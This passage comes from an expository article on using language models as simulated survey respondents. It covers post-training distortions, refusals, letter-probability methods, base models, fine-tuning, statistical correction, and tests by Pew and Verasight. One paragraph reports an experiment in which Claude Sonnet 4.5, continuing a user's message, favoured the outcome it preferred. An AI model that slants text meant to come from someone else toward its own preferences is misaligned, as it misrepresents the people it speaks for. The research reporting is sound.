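*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of post-training that could explain some of these errors. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text well requires some idea of who is writing it. Post-training then develops one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

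Marks and colleagues do not discuss surveys, but their account suggests two ways a model could respond to a persona prompt. It could simulate the respondent directly, as a base model would, or it could simulate the Assistant playing the respondent. In the second case, the Assistant's habits, such as politeness and caution about politics, could affect the answers. A persona who dislikes immigrants would then sound more polite and guarded than a real person with that view.

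One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that is meant to come from someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, it usually favoured the task that Claude prefers, whichever side of the coin stood for it. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

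If the same thing happens in a survey, simulated respondents will shift towards answers the Assistant prefers. The coin experiment does not establish that one character is playing another because, as Marks and colleagues point out, the model as a whole may have acquired the preferences, or may have learned to predict that events turn out as the Assistant would like. They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

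*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model is behaving like its usual Assistant. The model's position along this direction is "somewhat fragile", since deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can push it away from the Assistant. A good persona prompt might therefore remove much of the Assistant's influence. Researchers could test this by measuring the model's position while it answers a survey and checking whether its answers become more human-like as it moves away from the Assistant.

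### A simpler explanation

Post-training may just make likely answers likelier, with no character involved. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and that a base model knows this. A model that narrows its output might cube the odds of each answer. A model influenced by an Assistant who supports the policy might give the Assistant's answer half the time and the persona's the rest. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the results would be:

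| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Narrowed output | 98% | 23% | 76 points | 61% |
| Influence of the Assistant | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |

Narrowing exaggerates the difference between the parties but barely changes the total, while the Assistant's influence shrinks the difference and changes the total. The simulated votes in *Random Silicon Sampling* look like narrowing, because the total was accurate and party loyalty was almost perfect. The warmth ratings that the political scientists collected also look like narrowing, because simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. The Assistant is kindly, so its influence is unlikely to have added that hostility. But the post-trained models that Lyman and colleagues tested described both parties too gently,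 which fits the Assistant explanation better.

Narrowing alone does not explain the answers about same-sex marriage. It should inflate the 70% approval among White Americans more than the 57% among Black Americans, yet GPT-3.5 overstated White approval by 7 points and Black approval by almost 39. Either something else was pushing the answers towards approval, or the model's estimate of Black opinion was already wrong before any narrowing. If that error came from the original training text, post-training could have made it worse without having caused it.

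Even the uniform claims that Yu and colleagues found have more than one possible explanation. If most people in every group favour public surveillance, a model whose answers have narrowed to each group's majority view will produce claims in its favour for every group. Researchers need questions on which the majorities of different groups disagree to tell the explanations apart.

### Why nobody can yet blame the no-opinions rule

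These distortions appear in models whose developers discourage them from stating opinions, but those models have also had a great deal of other training, and none of these studies isolates the effect of training against personal opinions. The GPT-3.5 tests and the work by Yu and colleagues included no base models for comparison. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* included some, but the companies disclosed too little about how the models differed. Hu and colleagues had matched pairs of base and further-trained models, but could only measure the combined effect of everything the developer had done to each base model.

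Comparing answers from different dates does not solve the problem either. The political scientists sent identical prompts to GPT-3.5 in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model in late June. The June answers were close to those from April. By July, the coldest ratings had become noticeably warmer, and the warmest had fallen by a smaller amount. OpenAI could have caused this change by training the model to be less hostile, but new training text could also have caused it, and outsiders had no way to check.

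OLMo 2, a family of open models, allows a finer comparison because Hu and colleagues could test it after several stages of training. Their scores were:

| Model size | Base model | After training on example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

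Preference training, which researchers often blame for making models too uniform, here lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points but raised the other two models' scores by 30 and 8.5. All the post-trained versions answered by stating percentages, so a change in how they answered can't explain these differences. But each training stage mixes many kinds of examples, and the scores don't show what effect the examples about opinions had.

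### An experiment that could separate the causes

A research team could settle much of this by training several versions of one open base model. Each version would get the same general training in following instructions, plus an equal number of extra examples:

| Version | Extra examples |
|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary requests that have nothing to do with opinions or refusals |
| No opinions | The model declines to give its own view on contested questions |
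| Other refusals | The model declines unrelated requests, such as finding someone's home address |
| No opinions, with personas | Half the examples decline to give the model's own view, and half answer the same questions as a described person |

The team would train each version several times, since two training runs can differ by chance. It would then give every version and the base model the same personas, copied from real survey respondents. Some questions should divide the parties, some should be ones on which nearly everyone agrees, and some should cover harmless subjects such as food.

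If training against personal opinions distorts simulated answers, the "no opinions" version should be further from the human results than the control, mainly on contested questions. If the "other refusals" version is just as far off, learning to refuse is enough to cause the distortion, whatever the subject. If the control's answers are already as narrow as the other versions' and the base model's are not, general post-training is the cause. The version with personas tests whether a model can learn to withhold its own views and still simulate other people's.

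The team would also need to keep refusals from biasing the comparison, since each version could refuse to answer for different personas. It could compare the versions only on personas that all of them answered, then check the result using the probabilities each version assigns to the listed options for every persona, including those it refused. It should use these probabilities to read the base model's answers too.

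## Other ways to draw opinions from a model, and their costs

A model that would refuse a survey question still assigns some probability to each listed answer, and researchers can read those probabilities directly. They can also use a base model, ask about the group instead of the person, or add human data. Most of these methods make refusals rarer, or at least less visible, but each adds its own errors.

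### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

The researcher gives the model a question with lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. These probabilities rarely add up to 100%, because the model could also continue with something else, so the researcher rescales them so that they do. One prompt then gives a distribution of answers.

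Rescaling also removes any trace of a refusal. Suppose a question about a new tax has two options, and the model assigns these probabilities for two personas:

| Next token | First persona | Second persona |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (support) | 72% | 6% |
| "B" (oppose) | 24% | 2% |
| "I", opening a refusal | 3% | 90% |
| Anything else | 1% | 2% |
| Support after rescaling | 75% | 75% |

The model would nearly always refuse to answer as the second persona, but after rescaling the two personas look identical. The second persona's 75% is also calculated from very little probability. If a change of wording moved two points of probability from A to B, support would fall to 50% for the second persona but only to 73% for the first. A researcher can spot the problem by recording the letters' total probability before rescaling, which works much like a response rate.

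Providers don't always share enough token probabilities to make this check. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) could see only the five likeliest tokens from OpenAI's models, and they gave the same small value to every answer letter not among those five. If all five tokens were words that open a refusal, this method would record the refusal as an even split of opinion.

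Their main finding is that the order and labels of the answers affect a model's responses. They put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The questions ask for facts about a person, so the true shares are well known. In their example, which asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, a model gives "A" a probability of 0.82 and "B" 0.11 when A means yes. When A means no, it gives "A" 0.80 and "B" 0.15. After rescaling each pair to sum to 1, the share answering yes is 88% in the first order and 16% in the second.

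Every model showed a substantial bias linked to the letter A, about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. Pollsters deal with order effects by shuffling the options, and averaging a model's answers over all orders does the same. This cancels the preference for a letter, but it can't add information missing from the letter probabilities. In the example, the average is 52% yes, although most people in the census answer no.

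After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. The post-trained models' answers varied more but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The prompts described no persona, which made the task harder, but a model that drew on general knowledge of Americans should still have done better on the question about births.

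These results also change how to read *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which used the same method on Pew's questions. It found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are closest to an even split, so a model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to represent them whatever it learned in training. The researchers suggest that order and label effects could also explain the apparent shift towards liberal opinions after post-training.

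### Base models as respondents

Base models seldom refuse. Lyman and colleagues found that base models refused about 2% of the time when asked to give an opinion of a social group. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models also make better simulated respondents. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and of the 7B and 32B models in Olmo 3, an open family from the developer of OLMo 2.

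The test used 59 four-choice questions about economic matters that Pew asked Americans in September 2019. The researchers dropped the people who refused to answer and rescaled the remaining responses. The models answered under seven conditions: once with no group named, and once each as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

For emulation, each model wrote 100 replies per question in each condition. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already said, for example, that he was a Democrat. The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute. The prompts left out the answer options, which avoids the letter problem. A separate model then matched each reply to an option, and its choices agreed with a human coder's on 74% of 200 sampled replies.

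For estimation, the researchers showed the models the options and asked what percentage of the group would choose each one. They also gave this task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not test on emulation.

They measured errors with total variation distance, which treats all wrong answers alike, and Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move. Under Wasserstein distance, placing a tenth of the respondents one answer away from the truth adds 0.1, and three answers away adds 0.3. The table gives the averages over the seven conditions, and lower is better.

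| Model | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
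| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation than their post-trained versions in every condition and on both measures. The post-trained models' replies overlapped with each other 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' replies did, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words, even though the researchers had raised the setting that makes a model's replies more random.

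The base models did poorly in absolute terms. Their total variation distances were about the same as an even split's, and they beat the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. That is useful for a question with answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but less useful for one about which party somebody would vote for.

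The two kinds of model also made opposite errors about how much groups differ. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, in the human and simulated data. The base models typically shrank these distances to about 70% of their size in the human data, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

The base models may shrink real differences more than the 70% suggests, because sampling noise inflates the measured differences. With 100 replies per question, two samples from the same evenly divided group would differ by about 0.10 through chance alone.

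The base models also ranked the distances between groups more accurately. Their rank correlations with the human data were between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models, but the two correlations were almost the same for the 32B pair.

The doubled differences look more like a result of narrowing than of an Assistant pulling every persona towards its own opinion. But an Assistant that plays each group as a stereotype could also produce them, and Grief-Albert and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

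Even without refusals, some answers are missing because a base model may stray from the question. Only 79% to 87% of the base models' replies matched an answer option, and the share varied by group. For the 32B base model, it was 90% for very liberal personas and 82% when no group was named, so unusable replies can bias results in the same way as refusals. The researchers report no such figures for the post-trained models, so it is impossible to tell how much refusals contributed to those models' errors.

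The comparison has other weak points. The two kinds of model received different prompts, and all the questions were about economics, where opinion often follows party lines. But when the researchers instead measured the probability the models gave each answer letter, the base versions of Qwen3 still beat the post-trained ones at every size they tried, so the free-text format alone doesn't explain the base models' advantage.

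### Access to base models

Leading developers do not release the base versions of their most capable models. A researcher who wants to use a base model as a respondent therefore needs an open one, which is usually smaller and less capable, and the hardware to run it. One advantage is that a downloaded model stays the same, while a company can update its chat model at any time.

The lack of access also limits what people outside the companies can learn. Claude Opus 4.6 made the best estimates in the table, but they cannot compare it with its base version, and the test gives no evidence of how well it would emulate respondents or how often it would refuse. The advantage of base models might disappear or grow in larger models. A developer could help settle this by running the same 59 questions on its base model and publishing the results, without releasing the model.

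Open models with their safety training removed are not an obvious substitute. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that three such models predicted Taiwanese survey answers no better than the originals, and that the effect of removing the training varied by model family.

### Asking for the shares directly

Estimation suits a chat model because the model has less reason to refuse a request for a fact about other people than a request for its own opinion. It can still fail to provide usable shares, as GPT-4 did when asked about voters' views of Harris and Trump.

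In the table, post-training improved the estimates of the two larger models and made little difference to the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were better for very liberal people (total variation distance of 0.119) than for very conservative people (0.174).

Meister and colleagues show how much the method matters within a single model. They had GPT-4 express the opinions of the same groups in three ways, where an even split would have been off by 0.363:

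| Method | GPT-4's distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 |
| A written sequence of 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |

The letter probabilities were worse than an even split because nearly all the probability tended to fall on one or two answers. For this reason, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages instead.

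A simpler experiment by Meister and colleagues shows that this problem can occur even when the task requires no knowledge of people. They told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" did not match the ones in the prompt, although it came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probabilities directly. A model can therefore be given the right distribution and still fail to produce single answers in the right proportions.

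They call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap and measure it as

gap = (error of the written sequence ÷ error of the stated percentages) − 1.

For GPT-4, the gap was about 21% (0.278 ÷ 0.229 − 1). It was 44% for Claude 3 Opus, whose stated percentages were the most accurate in the test. GPT-3.5's gap was only 9%, but its stated percentages were the least accurate, so a small gap doesn't mean a model is accurate.

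The percentages a model states are guesses about opinion, though they are easy to mistake for measurements. Meister and colleagues also paid people to guess how groups would answer questions about politics and books. The people were off by 0.250 on average and GPT-4 by 0.204. A poll of people's guesses about what others think would be hard to defend, and GPT-4's guesses were only somewhat better.

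Some accurate estimates may also come from published polls that the model memorized. Pew's 2019 questions and results were available long before Claude Opus 4.6 was trained, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a question that nobody has asked. Few researchers have dealt with this problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared model and human predictions on new scenarios.

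The main drawback of estimation is that it produces no individual respondents. Suppose half the public supports stricter gun laws, half supports a carbon tax, and 45% support both. A model could estimate the support for each policy correctly. But if a researcher then created respondents by drawing each answer separately from those shares, only 25% would support both, and the two opinions would no longer be correlated. The researcher could ask for the share giving each combination of answers, but ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations. Studies of how opinions are related, like the third study by Argyle and colleagues, need some form of emulation.

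### Training a model on survey results

Including a few human survey results in the prompt makes the simulated answers more accurate. In tests by Meister and colleagues, 25% of simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of real Democrats. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a particular task, applies the same idea to thousands of questions.

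In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 US groups. Each prompt gives a group and a question, and training moves the model's probability for each answer letter towards the share of the group that chose that answer. The training penalty is the same kind used in pretraining, and it discourages the model from leaving out less common answers.

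On Pew questions about other topics, the error was 32% to 46% lower than with the best alternative for each model. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.173 to 0.106, measured by a version of Wasserstein distance. On this measure, an even split scores 0.178 and a fresh sample of the same human respondents would score 0.031. The improvement also held on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and for age groups that were not in the training data. The trained model's answers also varied with the group in the prompt, roughly as real answers do, while the original model's answers hardly varied.

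The same experiment with the chat version of Llama 2 7B suggests that much of the damage from post-training is reversible. Before fine-tuning, the chat version scored 0.308, far worse than an even split, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.109, almost as good as the fine-tuned base model. A larger gap remained on the General Social Survey, where the chat version scored 0.148 and the base model scored 0.121.

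Fine-tuning can also change what a refusal means. In Suh and colleagues' example, "Refused" is one of the lettered answers, so the model learns how many people in a group decline the question. The probability it assigns to that letter is then a forecast of human behaviour rather than a result of the developer's policy. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed such options because few people chose them. Their models therefore divide all the probability among substantive answers, and can't show that a question makes people in some countries reluctant to reply.

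Cao and colleagues trained seven models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B improved from 0.613 to 0.823. When they replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, it still scored 0.786. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions, and only a small part from learning about particular countries.

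Their models also did better on familiar questions than on new ones. In countries left out of training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.88 to 0.89 on questions it had seen and about 0.78 on questions it had not. This is a problem for pollsters, who mostly want to simulate answers to questions they haven't asked yet. All the models made countries look more alike than they are. Cao and colleagues advise against using any of them, fine-tuned or not, to simulate survey results today.

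### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Simulated data that closely match human data can still lead to a wrong conclusion, because the remaining errors may be linked to the trait under study. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression using those labels was still off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

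Statistical correction accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures the error. The researcher surveys a small random sample of people, simulates those same people, and also simulates a much larger set of personas from the same population. For an average or a percentage, the corrected estimate is

estimate = H − λ × (S_sample − S_all),

where H is the human result, S_sample is the simulated result for the people in the human sample, and S_all is the simulated result for the large set. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the model, to 1, which uses its answers in full.

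Suppose 50% of 100 people support a policy. The model gives 62% support when it simulates those 100 people and 60% when it simulates 10,000 other personas. This suggests the human sample is two points more supportive than the population, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 50 − (62 − 60) = 48%. If the model had overstated support by another ten points for everyone, the simulated figures would be 72% and 70%, and the estimate would still be 48%.

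This arrangement can also handle refusals. The formula doesn't require accurate simulated answers, only that the researcher produces them in the same way for both sets. The researcher can therefore enter a fixed value, such as 50%, wherever the model refuses, and keep every human answer. Refusals then make the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the researcher instead drops everyone for whom the model refuses, H covers only part of the human sample, and nonresponse bias returns. Stated percentages for each person's group would also work as the simulated answers, which avoids asking the model for an opinion.

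Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three questions: how many calories people ate in a day, whether they lived better than their parents, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They used four models and several ways of simulating answers. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A crude baseline that reused the previous day's diet or picked opinions at random was off by 24%.

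One of those methods was fine-tuning on the data from Suh and colleagues. The fine-tuned model's error on calories was 181%, which is perhaps unsurprising because it was trained on opinion polls. But on the two opinion questions it did about as well as a plain demographic prompt, with errors of 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for the prompt. The figure for living standards is hard to interpret because the scale counted "not sure" as one step beyond "much worse". Even so, fine-tuning that improves results across hundreds of questions may not improve them on the one a researcher cares about.

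With 100 human answers and a λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. Most of that accuracy came from the human answers, since the model's answers had little weight: the chosen λ averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. Setting λ to 1 made the estimates less precise than those from the 100 human answers alone.

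The gain in precision was small. It was largest on the diet question, where 100 people gave as precise an estimate as 114 would have otherwise. On the Supreme Court question, 100 people were equivalent to 101 to 103. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of moral dilemmas, where adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have.

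The variance of the estimate explains why. With unlimited simulated answers and the best λ, n people are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between their real and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.35 makes 100 people worth 114, and making them worth 200 takes a correlation of 0.71. A simulation that reproduced the overall distribution perfectly but gave the answers to the wrong people would have a correlation of 0 and add nothing. Better models should help, but people's opinions are only loosely tied to their other traits, and many people answer the same question differently on different days.

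Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model, but they can't use the same answers to correct its results, because the model would look more accurate on them than it really is. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

A correction for the whole population can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A pollster who wants reliable figures for a group needs enough people from that group to check the model's error there, and a small sample may include too few.

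The method also depends on who answers the human survey. If people who distrust institutions hang up on the pollster, H is biased, and correcting the simulation towards H gives the final estimate the same bias.

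## How simulated surveys now compare with real ones

Pew Research Center and Verasight have both compared simulated respondents with real ones, and some of the largest errors they found were on questions that a model has little reason to refuse. This suggests that refusals are not the main problem with silicon sampling.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew published its experiment, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), on 30 September 2026. Smith and five colleagues gave AI models profile information about people, had the models answer as those people, and compared the results with high-quality opinion polls. The simulations estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

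The errors for Black adults also appeared in an earlier study, *Random Silicon Sampling*, where GPT-3.5's answers were much further from those of Black respondents than from those of White respondents. The errors for Republicans are less consistent across studies. In the earlier study, the mismatch was larger for Democrats, but Pew interprets the research as showing that AI represents Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones.

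Refusals are a poor explanation for simulated surveys in which nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 70% of people favour a policy and a simulation shows 97%. For refusals alone to cause this, the model would have to refuse to answer for about 28 of every 100 personas, all of them opponents. Post-training that narrows a model's answers can produce the same result without any refusals.

Pew has a stake in the outcome because its reputation rests on interviewing people. Two days before the experiment came out, Deane (2026) restated Pew's commitment to doing so in *How Pew Research Center is*.

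### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight sells access to panels of human respondents, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations. Even so, its tests include some of the better results for simulations.

In its first report, Verasight compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones and tested five OpenAI models. According to the main results, as quoted by the statistics website FlowingData, the models were off by 4 to 23 percentage points on approval of President Trump and on the generic ballot, which asks which party people would vote for in a congressional election. GPT-4o-mini did best, and two newer models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse.

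Verasight's simulations came closer to real results in a later set of four experiments. A system called THESEUS differed from a real poll by 1.8 points on the generic ballot and 2.1 points on approval of Trump. Two real polls of 1,500 people each could easily differ by that much through chance. But on newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points.

The familiar questions are probably easier for two reasons. Pollsters have published thousands of results on presidential approval, and a model may have learned the usual figures from them. Party also predicts approval of a president very well, so a model given a persona's party can guess the answer without having been trained on any polls. A new question that sharply divides the parties would help to separate these explanations, because a model could answer it accurately from the persona's party but not from published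 results.

In December 2025, Verasight asked pollsters and market researchers to submit survey questions, then put them to 2,000 US adults. Using outside questions reduced the risk that the company would choose ones that simulations get wrong. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the simulated answers failed to match human ones on both political and non-political subjects. The model also never selected some answer options that real people chose.

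Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found that simulated answers about awareness, use and demand in a coffee survey were off by an average of 19.8 points. Simulated respondents reported drinking far more coffee and buying more of the surveyed brands than real people did, and the model overrated well-known brands. This may be the most informative test about refusals, because no developer trains its models to be reticent about coffee, yet these errors were larger than the worst one for THESEUS.

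Giving the model more information about each person has not reliably fixed the problem. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and a known attitude to the prompt. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy, and the extra data sometimes reduced it. In the coffee test, information about related behaviour reduced some errors, but not enough to make the simulation usable.

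### The 2026 Senate races

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* finalised its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote, so no model could have memorised the results.

The researchers began with a table of 21 million combinations of traits and places, each with an estimate of how many people fit it. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. They then drew 1,000 personas per state from the table and used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They compared the forecasts with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the same day as the forecasts.

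| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is found by squaring each state's error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It combines a lean shared by all the states with errors that differ from state to state:

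(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (state-to-state error)².

The state-to-state part of the error is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulation and about 5.1 points for the polls. Most of the simulation's disadvantage therefore came from leaning further towards the Republicans everywhere. It placed the states relative to one another nearly as well as the polls did.

That is a respectable result given that nobody was interviewed, but the personas came from a table that already matched how each state voted in 2024. The table therefore captured much of the difference between states before GPT-6-sol made any predictions. Comparing the model's forecast with one that repeated the 2024 results would show how much the model added.

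The Republican lean also fits poorly with the idea that post-training pulls simulated voters to the left. Another possible source is the table, since 2024 was a good year for Republicans and the model may have assumed that people would vote as they had before. The largest errors were among young people, independents and those who did not vote in 2024, whose past behaviour is least useful for predicting their vote. But polls leaned the same way, so part of the error may come from voters who decided in the last five weeks.

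Fourteen races are too few to show that polls are better in general, and the number of winners called correctly differed by only one race. Verasight regards elections as arguably the best case for simulation, because past results and party loyalty give a model so much information.

### Why one test exaggerated group differences and another shrank them

Verasight also compared its simulated voters with a large survey of real ones, the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between demographic groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. Pew, in contrast, found that simulation made group differences too large.

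The form of the answer could explain the conflict. Suppose 55% of younger voters and 45% of older voters favour a candidate, and a model's estimates match these figures. If the model gives the most likely answer for each persona, every younger persona will support the candidate and every older one will oppose them, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If it gives a probability for each persona instead, the gap can stay at 10 points. If uncertainty pulls those probabilities towards 50%, the gap shrinks.

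Verasight used probabilities. If each of Pew's digital twins gave a single answer instead, that difference alone could push the two results in opposite directions. This explanation would fit Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups when they answered as individuals. The subjects also differed, since Verasight looked at votes and Pew at a wider range of opinions.

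Throughout Verasight's work, simulated surveys have had larger errors for particular groups than for the whole public. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the average group error in the company's first report was 10 points, although the same method came within four points for the whole population on common political questions. The error reached 30 points for the smallest groups. Because such errors partly cancel in the total, a campaign that wants to know what young independents think can't rely on the accuracy of the overall result.

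### Respondents built from interviews

The most encouraging evidence comes from giving models much richer descriptions of people. Park and colleagues put interview transcripts from 1,052 people into prompts for GPT-4o and tested how well the resulting "agents" predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey. The usual summary of their result is a normalised accuracy of 0.85, as in *AI-generated survey data*.

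This does not mean that the agents got 85% of the answers right. People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and calculated

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matched ÷ share the person repeated.

If a person gave the same answers to 80% of the questions when asked again, an agent that matched 68% of their answers would score 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable because we shouldn't expect a simulation to predict someone better than their own earlier answers do. The interviews did not improve predictions of how people would play economic games, in which players make decisions about money.

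*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested a similar idea and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Its digital twins were based on each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions instead of interviews. In 19 preregistered studies, the researchers compared twins and humans on 164 outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between a twin's answers and the corresponding person's averaged only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the individual, which gave everyone much the same answer.

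The two results differ partly because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everybody is right 90% of the time, but its answers don't distinguish the people who say yes from those who say no. The comparison with the uninformed model suggests that the twins' accuracy also came mostly from giving common answers. Park and colleagues also used a long-running survey whose questions and results are widely published, while the twins were asked about subjects such as hiring algorithms, on which a model has less published material to draw on.

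A correlation of 0.20 also limits how much the twins can add to a real survey. By the formula for correcting simulated answers with human ones, 100 human respondents plus the twins would be about as informative as 104 human respondents alone. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins still do not replicate the views of the people they copy.

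Interviews may still be better than questionnaires, because someone who talks at length may reveal how they reason, which 500 tick-box answers might not. A direct test would be to build both kinds of twin for the same people and have them answer the same new questions.

### Repeating a simulation

In 2023, GPT-3.5's responses to identical prompts changed within months. Newer models can be steadier. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They created 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples for comparison.

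The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human ones. Three weeks is a short period, and a model update could still change the answers. Even so, the study shows that researchers without human data shouldn't treat agreement between repeated simulations as a sign of accuracy, because the model may be repeating the same error.

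### Simulated respondents who always have an opinion

In Verasight's first report, about 3% of the human respondents chose "don't know", while even the best model almost never did. The models' personas were less reticent than real people, although training a model to withhold its own opinions might be expected to have the opposite effect.

Three percent makes little difference to presidential approval, but having every persona give an opinion matters more on obscure subjects, where a large share of the public may have no view. A party that simulated voters' opinions of a little-known candidate could find firm support and opposition among personas whose real counterparts have never heard of him. A researcher who checked only for refusals would miss the error, since every persona had answered.

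### How much of the error refusals could explain

The formula for nonresponse bias gives a rough limit on how much error refusals could cause. The table shows how many refusals it would take to cause some of Verasight's errors if support among the personas the model refused to answer for differed from support among the rest by 30 or 60 points.

| Error | Size | Refusals needed, 30-point difference | Refusals needed, 60-point difference |
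|---|---|---|---|
| THESEUS on Trump approval | 2.1 points | 7% | 4% |
| THESEUS on its worst question | 12.8 points | 43% | 21% |
| Average error on coffee | 19.8 points | 66% | 33% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer as 8 to 10% of personas in each run of the abortion-stigma survey, which would be enough to cause an error like the first one. To cause the larger errors, a model would have to refuse far more often than most recent models have when given personas. GPT-4o-mini, the best model in Verasight's first report, never refused in the test of personas on cultural norms.

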